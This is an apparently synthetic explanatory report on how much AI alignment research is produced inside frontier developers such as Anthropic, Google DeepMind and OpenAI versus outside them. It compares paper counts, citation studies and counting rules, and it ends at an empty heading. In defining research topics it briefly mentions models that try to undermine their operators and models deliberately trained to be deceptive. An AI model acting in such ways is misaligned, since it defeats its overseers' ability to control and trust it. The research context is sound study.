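# The share of AI alignment research produced inside and outside frontier AI developers

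## What is being counted, and how a share is calculated

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers train models to follow instructions without causing harm, look inside models for the causes of their behaviour, and test whether a model that behaves well in the laboratory continues to do so elsewhere. Some work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but many work elsewhere. Several people have tried to measure how much research each group produces, and their estimates differ widely. Much of the difference comes from how they define alignment research and how they assign credit for papers written by people from different organisations, choices that are rarely explained alongside the headline figures.

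### Who produces it, and why the split matters

Four kinds of organisation produce most alignment research: frontier developers, universities such as Carnegie Mellon, nonprofits such as Redwood Research in California, and government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute has over 100 technical staff, according to its *The Alignment Project*. National statisticians divide research in much the same way. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for statistics on research and development, has separate chapters for business, government, higher education and private nonprofits, but its business category includes every company, not only frontier developers. In this report, inside work is work by a frontier developer's staff. All other work is outside work, including a safety paper from the engineering firm Robert Bosch.

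Funders have an obvious reason to want to know how alignment research is split between developers and outside researchers. OpenAI made the argument in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to a fund for outside researchers. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it said that developers are in a unique position to do work that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing power, but have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of inquiry, including conceptual and theoretical work. A company has some interest in believing that work on its strongest models belongs in-house, but funders can still use the distinction to decide what to look for.

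Independent checking is another reason the share matters. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers for any sign that someone else had tested the central claim through a replication, a third-party audit, or an external red-team study (in which outsiders try to make the system fail), and found none. The estimate is weak because it rests on ten papers and one coder, but even the top of its 95% interval, 27.8%, would be low for a field that studies catastrophic failure. The shortage of outside checks matters more if the companies that sell the models also write most of the evidence that the models are safe.

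A simple count of papers would also miss influence over what researchers study and cite. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies with six American universities and concluded that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI now drive what AI researchers study, tilting it towards safety concerns that suit their business. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch (2025) found that across AI research generally, industry-funded papers increasingly cite other industry-funded papers.

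### Where the field ends

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes alignment as steering advanced AI systems to "reliably act as we intend them to". Navaie's definition is stricter and requires a highly capable system to stay acceptably compatible with human values in the worst case, including when someone is trying to break it. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, which includes technical work, company procedures and government standards. Reliability means performing correctly and consistently, so a chatbot that invents legal citations has a reliability problem whatever its goals. AI ethics deals with fairness, accountability and the people harmed by existing systems.

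Hardly any dataset counts alignment alone. Strauss and colleagues pool "safety and reliability" and treat alignment as one of eight categories within it, alongside privacy, interpretability, ethics and others. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts much more broadly. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with an American author for 2019–2024 and gives them as 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a census of three leading conferences that treats reliability and ethics separately, found 2,328 safety papers between 2019 and 2026.

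Such a wide boundary also brings in different producers. Carnegie Mellon leads ETO's list of organisations with 646 articles. The ten companies with the most articles include Robert Bosch (93) and Baidu (76), but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The choice of database can also change which producers are counted. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open index of research, and had to collect them from the company's website.

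Including or excluding ethics research changes the result more than any other choice, and there is good evidence that safety and ethics are mostly separate literatures. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

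Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a co-authorship network, it is the fraction of ties that join two authors of the same type, here safety with safety or ethics with ethics. They found a homophily of 83.1%. It would be about 50% if authors in two groups of these sizes picked co-authors at random.

The study also gives homophily for each group, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, both lower than the overall figure of 83.1%. The figures match exactly if the overall calculation leaves out ties to authors with a mixed record, who make up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. The 83.1% therefore seems to describe the specialists. Nine in ten papers fall on one side or the other, but about half of the people who publish repeatedly have used the vocabulary of both fields at least once.

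The share of papers written inside frontier developers depends on whether ethics papers are counted along with safety papers. Including ethics roughly doubles the total, and Strauss and colleagues found ethics and bias work far more prominent at universities than at companies. Suppose frontier developers wrote a fifth of the pure safety papers and none of the pure ethics papers. For the same research, their share would be 20% of safety papers but about 10% of the two combined.

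The choice of which papers count as alignment research can also affect the share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 safety and ethics papers and classed 95.4% as not engaging substantially with the other field, even though both fields work on interpretability, misuse and the learning of human preferences. For ethics, they used the full proceedings of two conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection with papers from 35 prominent labs and individual researchers. This method is sensible for comparing topics but would be a poor basis for calculating an inside share, because the result would partly depend on which labs and researchers were chosen.

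### Dividing the credit for a paper

After deciding which papers belong to the field, an analyst has to decide who gets credit for each one. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018*, identified 32 published methods for doing this. Gauffriau also reports that the choice of method could affect the results in two thirds of a sample of 99 bibliometric studies, and that many such studies never justify their choice. Four counting rules cover nearly all published work on alignment.

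Any-affiliation counting, which specialists call full counting, credits a whole paper to every organisation with at least one author on it. It is easy to apply, but it counts a paper more than once when its authors work at different organisations. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) points out that the sum over all countries exceeds the number of papers in the world, and totals across organisations are inflated in the same way. The review also notes an argument that full counting measures participation, while its main alternative measures contribution.

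The alternative is fractional counting, which gives each paper one unit of credit and divides it equally among its authors. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, distinguish this author-level version from one that divides the credit equally among organisations. In their example, a paper has nine authors at one organisation and one at another. Splitting by author gives the organisations 0.9 and 0.1 of the credit, while splitting by organisation gives them 0.5 each. They prefer the author-level split in such a case, on the reasonable assumption that the nine authors together contributed more than the one.

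The two main rules have a fixed relation. Take N papers, where paper i has n_i authors and k_i of them work at frontier developers. Then:

any-affiliation inside share = (number of papers with k_i ≥ 1) / N

fractional inside share = (sum of k_i / n_i over all papers) / N

Since k_i / n_i is at most 1, the fractional share cannot exceed the any-affiliation share. The gap is widest when papers have only one or two authors from developers and many outside authors.

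This holds only if both shares have the same denominator, and in practice they may not. Strauss and colleagues count 383 company papers and 795 university papers before adjusting for authorship, which makes the companies' share 33%. After the adjustment the figures are 255 and 438, and the share goes up, to 37%. The reason is that about two fifths of the credit belonged to co-authors outside the eleven institutions in the study, and it dropped out of the total. Put the 255 over all 1,178 papers instead and the companies have 22%. (The five companies include Meta and Microsoft, so none of these is quite an inside share as defined above.)

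First-author counting credits the whole paper to the first author's organisation, on the assumption that this person usually did the most work. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this method to track which sector leads joint papers at AI conferences. Waltman and van Eck warn that the assumption fails in fields that list authors alphabetically. Primary-organisation counting also credits a single organisation, but relies on a person or a language model to judge which one led the work. This can correct for a misleading author order, though two careful judges may disagree.

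### Citations, people and money

Shares can also be calculated from citations, which are a rough measure of attention. Like papers, citations need a crediting rule. If two of a paper's four authors are at OpenAI, Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with half the paper and half its citations. Papers with authors in several countries get more citations on average than papers from one country. If the same is true of papers from several organisations, the rule matters even more for citations than for papers, because any-affiliation counting credits the most-cited work several times.

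Counting people avoids the problem of shared papers, since a researcher can't spend the same hour working in two places. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers make one FTE but a headcount of two. The OECD also separates an organisation's research employees (internal staff) from non-employees who contribute to its research (external staff).

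Spending can be counted by who does the research or by who pays for it, and the two counts can differ widely. The UK government put the Alignment Project, the fund that OpenAI joined, at over £27 million for some 60 projects across eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were also among the backers. The fund counts as outside spending when classified by who does the research, but at least a fifth of it counts as inside spending when classified by who pays. Totals like this can also change sharply from year to year. The government announced a second round for summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

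### One paper under every rule

A hypothetical paper has five authors. The first is on a nonprofit's fellowship programme, a fixed-term placement in which a newer researcher works under a mentor. Two others work at a frontier developer and two at a university. Over six months, the fellow worked on the project full time, the university authors half time, and the developer's staff one day a week. The nonprofit spent $100,000, the university $60,000 and the developer $40,000. The nonprofit's money came from a grant by the developer. The paper has 100 citations.

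| Measure | Developer | University | Nonprofit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation | 1 | 1 | 1 | Inside (and also outside) |
| Fractional, by author | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 40% inside |
| Fractional, by organisation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% inside |
| First author | 0 | 0 | 1 | Outside |
| Primary organisation, if the fellow led | 0 | 0 | 1 | Outside |
| Citations, any affiliation | 100 | 100 | 100 | Inside (and also outside) |
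| Citations, fractional by author | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% inside |
| Working time, in FTE years | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% inside |
| Spending, by performer | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | 20% inside |
| Spending, by funder | $140,000 | $60,000 | $0 | 70% inside |

A field made up entirely of such papers would be 100% inside by the any-affiliation rule and 0% inside by first author, and both figures would be correct. Any-affiliation counting shows how often developers are involved in the work, while first authorship better indicates who carried it out. The last row is the most relevant to concerns about dependence on developers' money, but it is the hardest to fill in for real papers because few of them state what they cost.

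### Three views of the present split

People who look at the field today reach one of three conclusions. Some hold that outside producers make most alignment research, and they can point to counts of papers by lead organisation. Others hold that the frontier developers make the most influential part, and their main evidence is citations. A third group holds that the line between inside and outside is too blurred for any single number. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by a group of social science PhD students of co-authorship in 200 papers, leans toward the third view. Universities are the most central institutions in its network and the frontier developers are surprisingly insular, but the network is connected by a small group of researchers with several affiliations, many of whom switched between academia and industry in mid-career. The students liken the field to a "trading zone".

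## The case that most alignment research is produced outside

The simplest argument that most alignment research is produced outside frontier developers is that outsiders write most of the papers. The best evidence is the 2026 conference census mentioned earlier. Of the 55,794 papers that the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, 2,328 were safety papers, and about one in ten of those had an author at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. That figure comes from any-affiliation counting, the rule that gives developers the highest share.

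### How the census worked

Conference papers are a sensible thing to count because every paper in the census passed selective review. The three conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout the period. Developers and outsiders also face the same reviewers, which isn't true of work a company puts on its own website.

The compilers gave the title and abstract of every accepted paper to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model. The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, meaning frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to it. Leaving out ethics papers tends to raise the developers' share. The compilers admit that the boundary between the first two classes is fuzzy, and an abstract can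 make an ordinary robustness paper sound like a safety paper. They published the model's reasoning for each safety paper so that others can check it.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
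| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Two conferences accepted more safety papers in 2026 than all three did in 2025. Of all the papers, 2,113 (91%) are from 2024 to 2026. Any share calculated over the whole period therefore mostly reflects those three years and is weak evidence about 2019 to 2022, when there were only 114 papers.

### The developers' tenth

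The compilers searched the opening pages and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, a thank-you or a passing mention. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

Those add up to 232, or 10% of the 2,328. A paper with authors at two of the developers is counted twice, so the three developers' combined share is 10% or a little less. Fractional counting would lower it further, because developers' staff often join projects led by others (Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers).

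Two things could push the figure up. First, the compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would bring the developers to about 258 papers, or 11%. Second, and more important, a wider definition of "frontier developer" could include Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, which also train large general-purpose models. In ETO's much broader count of safety articles for 2019–2024, Microsoft has 326, Tencent 162, Alibaba 125 and Meta 124, compared with 363 for the company at the top of the list. The wider definition could plausibly double the inside share of conference papers, but only to about a fifth. To reach half, developers would need authors on 1,164 papers, five times as many as the census found for the three.

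A stricter definition of alignment doesn't change the result much either. Adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail), red-teaming and safeguards account for 783 of the papers, about a third. Someone who thinks of alignment mainly as giving a model the right goals might exclude them all. Even if none of the excluded papers came from the three developers, the developers' share of the remaining papers would be 15%.

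### Growth from outside the safety organisations

In the census, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to an organisation or funder on the compilers' list. In 2026 the figure was 150 of 954, excluding 45 papers whose full text the compilers couldn't retrieve. Papers with a link increased 30-fold, while papers without one increased 200-fold, from 4 to 804, and made up about 85% of the growth. Most of the new safety papers therefore come from people with no detectable tie to the organisations that specialise in the subject.

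The list includes nonprofits, academic institutes such as Mila in Montreal, fellowship programmes and funders as well as developers, so the fall from 56% to 16% doesn't show that the developers' share declined. About 120 of the papers credit Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and a university paper with one of its grants counts as linked even if no company was involved. The 804 unlinked papers could also include some from companies that the compilers didn't track.

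However, the 2026 figure puts an upper limit on the joint share of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three are on the list, so unless some affiliations were missed, the 150 linked papers include every paper with an author at any of them. Their joint share that year was therefore at most 16%, and it was lower if any of the 150 had no author at the three.

The 2019 figure is nearly useless as a baseline because it covers only nine papers, so one more or one fewer with a link would move the share by 11 percentage points. The whole period from 2019 to 2025 is a better baseline. Of the roughly 600 papers in the census with a link, about 450 date from that period, which is about a third of the period's 1,300 or so papers. The linked share seems to have halved since then, to a sixth. Part of the drop may come from the list of known organisations, since such lists tend to lag behind a field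 growing this fast.

### Georgetown's larger count

An older count covers far more papers and finds the work spread even more widely across organisations. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with output up 315% over the period. No organisation produced more than 2% of them, according to a news report, DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). ETO's own summary names Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the largest producers but doesn't give their shares.

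The ceiling is easy to believe because it would allow one organisation 600 articles, and articles are spread even more widely across organisations in the newer data. Carnegie Mellon has the most articles in the 2019–2024 edition, but its 646 are only 1.1% of the total. The ten most productive companies have 1,787. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among them, so each has at most 76, the number for the tenth company. Even with 76 added for each and no correction for double counting, the twelve companies account for 3.4% of the total.

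That is much lower than the census figure, and there are good reasons not to take it at face value. The first is that ETO's definition is broad, covering any research focused on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. Explainability, bias, user training and the testing of deployed systems all qualify. Many university departments work on these topics, and frontier developers account for a small part of this research regardless of what they do on alignment. ETO chose the definition to suit many ideas of safety, and it warns readers who use a narrower one that its numbers may cover a different body of work.

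The classifier is also rough. ETO's staff labelled some articles by hand, then used those labels to choose simple rules, many based on keywords, that were each right at least 74% of the time. ETO used the rules to label a much larger set of articles and trained the final model on those labels. *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO's update for 2018–2023, acknowledges that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

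Missing affiliations are a more serious problem for calculating shares. According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article that doesn't list its authors' organisations stays in the overall total but may drop out of the counts by organisation, which makes every organisation's share look smaller. The number of missing affiliations may be growing. Articles with American authors made up 40% of the total for 2017–2022, 30% for 2018–2023 and 21% for 2019–2024. Each edition has five of its six years in common with the one before, so a real shift could hardly be that fast. Missing affiliations or changes to the underlying database are more likely explanations. If half of all articles lacked an affiliation, the companies' 3.4% share would really be about 7%.

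The finding that nobody has more than 2% of the field also doesn't show that most of the research is done outside companies, since fifty companies with 2% each would produce the same result. The largest producer in the 2018–2023 edition was Google, ahead of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) noted that Google and Microsoft were among the biggest contributors in the earlier data while OpenAI hardly featured, and that much of the companies' work dated from before ChatGPT. Georgetown's count is good evidence that safety research in the broadest sense happens in a great many places, but the census is a better guide to the share of the three leading developers.

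### From more papers to more progress

Some people go further and argue that outsiders have contributed more to making AI safe. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made a version of this case in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023), arguing that outsiders had probably done most of the relevant work and that their share was rising quickly. The argument rests on how many people can take part. Millidge guessed that even the largest developers had no more than about 50 people each on alignment and interpretability, and that all the companies together had perhaps a few hundred, while universities and hobbyists had orders of magnitude more.

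Millidge conceded that a developer's employee may get more done than a typical PhD student. But the companies organise research in large teams and follow one another's work closely, so their projects tend to be similar. Thousands of students and hobbyists who don't coordinate will try more ideas, including many that no company would pick. The companies have the advantage once an idea has been shown to work and needs to be applied at scale.

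Outsiders can only do this research if they have models to experiment on. Most alignment methods require a researcher to look at a model's internal activity or change its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and paid access to a company's model allows neither. Millidge imagined that nobody had openly released a large model after BERT, an early language model. Outsiders could still have done some interpretability work on BERT and on image models, but almost all the later work on language models, which used GPT-2 and Llama, would have been lost. This example also complicates the case for outside research, because outsiders relied on models that OpenAI (GPT-2) and Meta (Llama) had paid to train and then given away.

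The claim came up again in October 2024 on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024). The post shared *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review that found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI over two and a half years. One commenter, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, considered this strong evidence for Millidge's view. To Cirstea, the number seemed tiny compared with everything researchers had posted online in the same period, and he wouldn't have been surprised to find more than 90 outside papers on unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a trained model) alone.

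Another commenter, Arthur Conmy, listed Google DeepMind interpretability papers that the review had missed, which showed that its total was too low. Conmy estimated that it had missed about half of that team's output. Cirstea's argument still holds after a fairly large correction, because doubling the developers' count from 80 to 160 papers would leave them well short of half. The three conferences accepted 519 safety papers from 2022 to 2024, a period only five months longer than the review's, and conference papers are a fraction of what researchers post online.

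Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, didn't think counting papers was a good strategy but agreed with much of the conclusion. Greenblatt thought outside research looked competitive with the developers' in total and had probably produced more "differential safety progress". Lukas Finnveden asked what "differential" meant. If it meant progress on safety minus progress on capabilities, the companies could do far more safety research than everyone else and still make less differential progress, because they also do the most to increase capabilities. Greenblatt replied that the word was probably a mistake and that the comparison covered only research intended to help with safety, weighted by its quality.

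With that correction, Greenblatt's claim is fairly strong. It says that outsiders had done more for safety, even after allowing for the quality of the work. This avoids the usual objection to paper counts, but it is one expert's judgement, given in a few sentences of a comment thread with no examples to test it against. Redwood is an outside organisation, so Greenblatt knows outside work well and may also be inclined to rate it highly. The claim is also old by the standards of the field. Three quarters of the safety papers in the census come from the 2025 and 2026 conferences, most or all of which took place after Greenblatt wrote.

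### What conference counts leave out

The census compilers warn that a large part of safety research never reaches the main conferences, appearing instead in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. Counting only conference papers could easily miss developers' work, because developers have their own outlets and their staff don't need a conference paper to get noticed. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which began in 2023. A reader pointed out that this collection left out a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work.

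By a rough calculation, the developers' share would rise from 10% to 23% if all 378 of those items were safety research, none were also conference papers, and outsiders published nothing except at conferences. All three assumptions favour the developers, and the first is far from true, since much of Google DeepMind's index is about scientific applications. To reach half under the same assumptions, the three developers would need about 1,860 safety publications that the census missed. Counting every short research note on a company blog as a paper might produce that many, but then the outsiders' forum posts would have to count as well.

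Outsiders publish a great deal away from the conferences. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader new to AI safety built a database of nearly 4,000 papers, mostly by searching through citations. The search began with about 350 papers and gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about safety. This method has trouble with work that people read on a website. It initially missed two papers from Transformer Circuits, the site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, because hardly anyone had cited the preprint versions. But it found most of the site's other papers, so the gap looks modest.

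The mix of topics is a harder problem. The census has 657 papers on interpretability but only nine on control, which means getting useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to undermine its operators. It has five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it. The counts for control and model organisms are probably too low, because each paper is assigned only one topic and a control paper may well be listed under monitoring (53 papers) or scheming and deception (34). Even together, though, the four topics account for only 101 papers, or 4%. The census therefore shows that outsiders write most conference papers on interpretability and on training models to behave well, but not who does most of the work on models that might turn against their developers, which some researchers consider the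 central problem in alignment.

The developers don't necessarily dominate those missing topics. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* lists model organisms among the areas where the three companies had published little or nothing by mid-2024. Outside nonprofits may be doing the work and posting it in places neither count covers.

Finally, a paper count gives a few students' summer project the same weight as a year's work by a large team. The person who built the Claude database thought that most of its papers were not substantive, and blamed academia for rewarding novelty and citations whether or not the work makes AI safer. This is a newcomer's impression, formed partly from AI-written summaries, so it deserves limited weight. The census compilers offer it some support, though. They recommend improving the quality and relevance of safety research instead of only adding papers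 and people. They also gave up on scoring each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk because language models did it badly.

If the complaint about academic papers is right, the outside total shrinks more than the inside one. In the census, outsiders wrote about nine papers without any of the three developers for every paper with a developer's name on it. Even if the developers get full credit for joint work, their average paper would have to be worth about nine of the others for the two groups to have contributed equally. That is a high bar for a typical paper, but research is very uneven, and a few methods that everyone adopts can outweigh hundreds of papers that nobody uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is an obvious candidate for such a method. By Millidge's own account, big companies did almost all the work on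 it until Meta released Llama in 2023.

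## The case that frontier developers produce the most influential work

Frontier developers do much better when research is measured by citations, the usual measure of influence, than by number of papers. The main evidence comes from Strauss and colleagues, who compared five companies with six American universities. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

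Strauss and colleagues see frontier developers' influence over research as a problem, and they want developers to share data on how their products behave in use. A finding of concentrated influence suits that argument, but they had no reason to flatter the developers.

### Papers and citations compared

The team searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with an author at one of the eleven institutions and a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. They added research from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, leaving out product announcements and system cards, which describe a new model and its tests. This gave 9,439 papers on generative AI, and the team used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out the 1,178 on safety and reliability. They took citation counts from Google Scholar and counted both papers and citations fractionally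 by author.

Companies wrote about a third of the safety papers. For generative AI research as a whole, safety included, the figures adjusted for authorship are:

| Institution | Citations | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 69,453 | 969 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 17,709 | 64 | 278 |
| Meta | 12,584 | 64 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 11,973 | 369 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 8,127 | 62 | 131 |
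| **All five companies** | 119,845 | 1,527 | 78 |
| Stanford | 19,701 | 828 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 17,030 | 878 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 13,010 | 433 | 30 |
| MIT | 12,276 | 607 | 20 |
| UC Berkeley | 9,705 | 421 | 23 |
| New York University | 7,136 | 411 | 17 |
| **All six universities** | 78,858 | 3,578 | 22 |

The companies have 30% of the papers and 60% of the citations. OpenAI's 64 papers have nearly as many citations as Stanford's 828, and Google DeepMind has more citations than the top four universities combined.

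However, Google DeepMind is the only developer that ranks above every university in this table. Stanford is ahead of OpenAI, and Anthropic trails five of the six universities. But Anthropic leads them all on safety because it concentrates on the subject. About 16% of the companies' papers are on safety, compared with 12% of the universities'.

### The chance of a very highly cited paper

An average can mislead when a handful of papers have thousands of citations each. Strauss and colleagues therefore also estimated how likely a paper was to be among the top 1% by citations. They used a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

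logit(probability that a paper is in the top 1%) = β₀ + β(topic) + γ(group) + δ(topic, group)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). "Topic" is one of eight safety categories or none of them, and "group" is company or university. The last term allows the companies' advantage to differ by topic. University papers had a chance of about 1–2% or less, while the chance for company papers rose to around 9%. The team calls this a 4.5-fold increase in the odds, but 4.5 is the ratio of the two probabilities (9% to 2%). The odds increase by a factor of 4.8.

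Company papers collected more citations than university papers even within the same category, which counters the objection that companies are cited more only because they work on more fashionable topics.

The regression adjusts for very little and has no term for the year of publication or the number of authors. It has a separate term for every combination of topic and group, so its estimates are the percentage of papers in each combination that are in the top 1%, which a simple table could have shown. The top 1% of 9,439 papers is only about 94 papers, divided among as many as 18 combinations. In the smaller categories, two or three famous papers could account for the whole effect.

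### Alignment and testing for companies, ethics for universities

The companies' influence on safety research comes mainly from two topics, model alignment and testing. Universities are much stronger in ethics and bias.

A chart by Strauss and colleagues divides each institution's safety citations by topic and labels every segment with at least 150 citations. The 34 labelled segments total about 29,500 citations. The three largest, with 4,390, 3,687 and 3,128, make up 38% of that total, and all three are almost certainly company work on alignment or testing. Three organisations' work on one or two topics therefore accounts for a large part of the influence in this dataset.

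The alignment and testing categories are both broad. The definition of alignment covers making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so it includes methods that mainly make a chatbot more useful as well as methods that stop it deceiving people. Testing includes benchmarks of what a model can do as well as tests of whether it is dangerous. The totals don't show who influences research on deceptive or power-seeking models, because that work is only part of the alignment category.

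Company papers are also highly cited on some subjects that have little to do with alignment. In the full set of generative AI papers, nine company papers on medical subjects have 1,239 citations, while 53 university papers have 880. On finance, nine company papers and 36 university papers have about 1,740 citations each in total. Only a quarter of the medical papers and a fifth of the finance papers are safety research. Universities are well ahead on misinformation, with 1,385 citations to the companies' 548, but the medical and finance figures suggest that much of the companies' advantage would exist whatever they wrote about. Their alignment papers may be better than other people's, but high citation counts are weaker evidence of that if their finance papers are also highly cited.

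### Which companies, and which papers

The result changes little without Microsoft and Meta, which many people would not count among the frontier developers in alignment. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 1,095 papers and 95,289 citations, or 23% of the papers and 55% of the citations in the comparison with the six universities.

Including Google affects the result far more. The study combines Google and DeepMind, so their 69,453 citations include citations of work by Google staff who had nothing to do with DeepMind or alignment. Without Google and DeepMind, the other four companies have 39% of the citations, and the universities have the majority. If only OpenAI and Anthropic were compared with the six universities, they would have 25% of the citations from only 3% of the papers. The claim that developers' papers are unusually influential holds under all of these changes,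 but developers no longer have most of the influence once Google and DeepMind are excluded.

The totals also depend heavily on individual papers. The most important is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which OpenAI published in 2022. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make a language model do what users asked. Strauss and colleagues note that the paper has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors, but seems to be missing from their data. The data include an earlier version under another title, with no citations recorded.

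Those 13,000 citations are about as many as the University of Washington's 433 papers have in total. Adding them would raise OpenAI's average from 278 citations per paper to about 480. The effect on safety citation counts would be larger still, since 13,000 equals 44% of the safety citations labelled in the chart for all eleven institutions combined.

People who think developers produce the most influential work can fairly object that omitting this paper understates their case. The paper made training on human feedback a routine step in building chatbots, and no university paper in the sample is known to have had a comparable effect. But because one paper can change the total so much, the total is a poor guide to the other 1,178 papers. It mostly measures whether an organisation had one or two enormous successes.

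The success is also open to interpretation. Training on human feedback made models better at following instructions and less likely to produce harmful text, which is alignment by most definitions, but it also made them much easier to sell. Many of the 13,000 citations presumably come from people with no particular interest in safety who were building a more capable chatbot or identifying the model they had used. Citation counts don't distinguish these people from researchers who built on the paper to make models safer.

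### The rest of the field

The comparison covers only eleven institutions. It leaves out every university except six in the United States, and every nonprofit and government institute, including Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The companies' 60% is their share of citations to work from these eleven institutions, so adding any of the omitted institutions to the denominator would lower it.

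ETO, the Georgetown project, provides a rough check on the wider field by listing the organisations with the largest number of highly cited safety articles. An article counts as highly cited if it is in the top tenth by citations for its year. Articles are best compared within the same year because older papers have had longer to collect citations. The percentages below show each organisation's highly cited articles as a share of all its safety articles from 2019 to 2024.

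| Organisation | Safety articles | Highly cited | Highly cited, % of its articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 119 | 33% | 199.5 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 86 | 26% | 99.7 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 145 | 25% | 56.5 |
| UC Berkeley | 412 | 87 | 21% | 84.4 |
| Stanford | 445 | 93 | 21% | 71.1 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 126 | 20% | 90.3 |
| MIT | 452 | 86 | 19% | 73.5 |

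Google does best per article by a wide margin. A third of its safety articles are among the most cited of their year, compared with a fifth at the leading American universities. Because this measure compares articles from the same year, the age of Google's papers can't be the main reason for its advantage. But Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon each have a larger number of highly cited articles than Google because they publish much more. In ETO's previous figures, for 2017 to 2022, Google had the largest number of any organisation.

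Google's share of the whole field is small even on this measure. American authors contributed to 1,643 highly cited articles, which ETO gives as 30% of the total, so there must be about 5,500 worldwide. Google's 119 are 2% of them. Google does better on total citations. Its 363 articles have about 72,000 citations, equal to an eighth of the citations of all safety articles with an American author, although it has only 3% as many articles as that group. Its share of citations worldwide would be lower.

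These figures can't show how influential OpenAI and Anthropic are, since neither appears in ETO's lists and both publish much of their work on their own websites. ETO's definition of safety is also very broad, and a narrower one might well give Google a larger share. Still, the figures are the closest thing to a field-wide test, and they support a more modest claim, that a typical safety article from a leading company attracts far more attention than a typical one from a university. Most of the highly cited work comes from outside the leading companies.

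All of this evidence is fairly old. Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of their study in IEEE Access in 2026, but it covers the same 1,178 papers, with the same cut-off of March 2025. Most of the safety papers in the conference census are newer than that. They have had only about a year to collect citations, so even a perfect count would still be a poor measure of their influence.

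### What citations can show

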